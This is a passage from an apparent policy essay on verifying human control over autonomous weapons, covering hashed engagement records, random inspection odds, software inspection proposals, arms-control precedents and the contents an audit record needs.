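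Weapons that destroy themselves in an attack also destroy their glass boxes. Altmann suggests that these weapons send their data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute both hashes. This is practical, but it removes the separate record on the weapon, so inspectors have to rely on the console. According to Kallenborn, Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones, and many of them crash into their targets. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, but this is more plausible for a large reusable aircraft than for a cheap single-use drone.

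Recorders also break, as they did before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. Zhao's rules for auditors suggest that in such cases the auditor should report that the evidence can't settle the question, name the missing record, and treat its loss as a separate failure. Otherwise, a state could benefit from losing its most damaging records.

Gubrud and Altmann say that someone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but each has a readable time next to it, and these times would show when and how often a state's consoles had launched attacks. Encrypting the times would reduce this risk. Delivering them late would too, but it would also give forgers more time.

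Handing over the file is more sensitive because the sensor video shows what the drone can see. If the console hashed each part of the file separately, the state could disclose the film of the operator and withhold the sensor video, and inspectors could still verify the part they received. But they would not know whether the operator had been looking at a tank or a tractor. Judging appropriateness usually requires knowing this, so at least one cleared inspector would have to see the sensor video.

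Under the 2013 proposal, only the treaty organisation, not victims' families, could demand a file, and only if it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. Gubrud later suggested adding some routine random checks. These may matter more than the right to investigate suspicions, because they don't require one government to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but nobody has ever conducted one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

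A modest number of random requests can also be effective. If 5 percent of recorded attacks broke the rule, 60 random requests would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. If only 1 percent did, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. These odds apply only to attacks that the state recorded.

A government could start depositing hashes without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold them as a confidence-building measure, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a paper about business software, lists existing places to deposit them, including timestamping services and public logs. A legislature's auditor or a court could also hold them. If the Pentagon had deposited hashes of the Minab target files on the day of the strike, an inspector could check today whether anyone had changed those files during the months of internal review.

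### Other methods and a nuclear precedent

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, returns to the idea of inspecting the weapon, but inspectors would examine only the subsystem that fires and trace where its instructions can come from. The operating system and other secret parts would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that AI might be running in them. If a firing instruction could come from a closed part, they couldn't certify that a human controls the weapon.

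Inspecting the software has the advantage of working before anyone dies. To detect later changes, Mittelsteadt proposes hashing the approved code and possibly monitoring the faint radiation the computer emits while running it. But the inspection would show only whether the software could give the order to attack, not how carefully a person chose the target, so it suits a fixed ban on machine decisions better than a flexible standard.

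States have already built devices that check one fact about a rival's weapon with little intrusion. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts developed a detector that told the two apart by their neutron emissions. A glass box would also require little intrusion, but the detector measured the missile itself, whereas a hash is computed from a file that the inspected state wrote. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no equally objective test.

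Flight recorders are a closer match, and the Tornado's recorder helped the British board in 2003. They work well partly because a crash is hard to hide and investigators can often recover the recorder themselves. After an attack on another country, the attacker still has the recorder, so investigators have only the physical evidence at the site.

Political support for any of these inspections is weak. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The UN expert group's decision to drop its traceability language fits this trend.

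Alternatively, a state could prove its own compliance without waiting for others. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, say this requires a detailed written procedure, open data, and perhaps independent observers. Attack files are rarely open, but a state could publish their hashes at once and release selected files years later. It would have much more reason to do so when it expected false accusations than when it expected true ones, so the files it released wouldn't be a fair sample.

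### What an engagement record must contain

An auditor can use Gubrud and Altmann's file to check whether a human ordered the attack. Under a flexible standard, the auditor also needs a statement, written before the attack, of how much human involvement the circumstances required.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers part of a solution by proposing that armed forces digitally sign and register the mission plan, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent for each autonomous system. Its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. A commander could use the same procedure to set the required level of human involvement before an attack. The commander would state who must check what, and why, and register a hash of that statement before launch.

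The auditor then needs evidence on each of the four variables, both as the commander expected them to be and as they turned out.

| Variable | Lodged before the attack | Recorded during and after it | What an auditor could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | Area, duration, known civilian traffic and expected jamming | What the operator's screen showed, which links worked and how many seconds were available | Whether the operator had the time and information that the plan assumed |
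| Target type | Permitted targets and the evidence required for each | The sources on this target, their dates, and who opened them | Whether anyone checked the target against a second source |
| System capability | Software version, test conditions and known errors | The recommendation, any confidence score or warning, and who overrode it | Whether the system was working within its tested limits and the operator knew its weaknesses |
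| Civilian risk | The limit on expected harm and who approved it | The estimate, its source and time, later signs of civilians, and the damage assessment | Whether the estimate was current and whether anyone acted when it changed |

The record should also show which person or machine carried out each step of verifying the target. Sari (2026) divides this legal duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the actual person or object to attack. Sari argues that the duty continues until the actual target has been identified, so a person cannot complete it just by switching on an autonomous weapon. If that is right, the record has to continue after launch, and a drone that searches by itself has to save the image it acted on.

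The table has no rule for weighing variables that conflict, but if the commander writes down a reason, somebody else can assess the choice. Before switching on the missile defence, the captain of the warship in a strait beneath an airline route could write that the crew must check the speed and height of every track unless three or more missiles approach at once. Nobody has time to write during an attack, but the system logs the number of tracks and whether the crew opened the flight data, so nobody needs to. If the ship fires at a single track without that check, the auditor can identify the breach. If the crew followed the instruction and still shot down an airliner, the auditor can ask whether three was a sensible threshold, and the captain would have to justify it.
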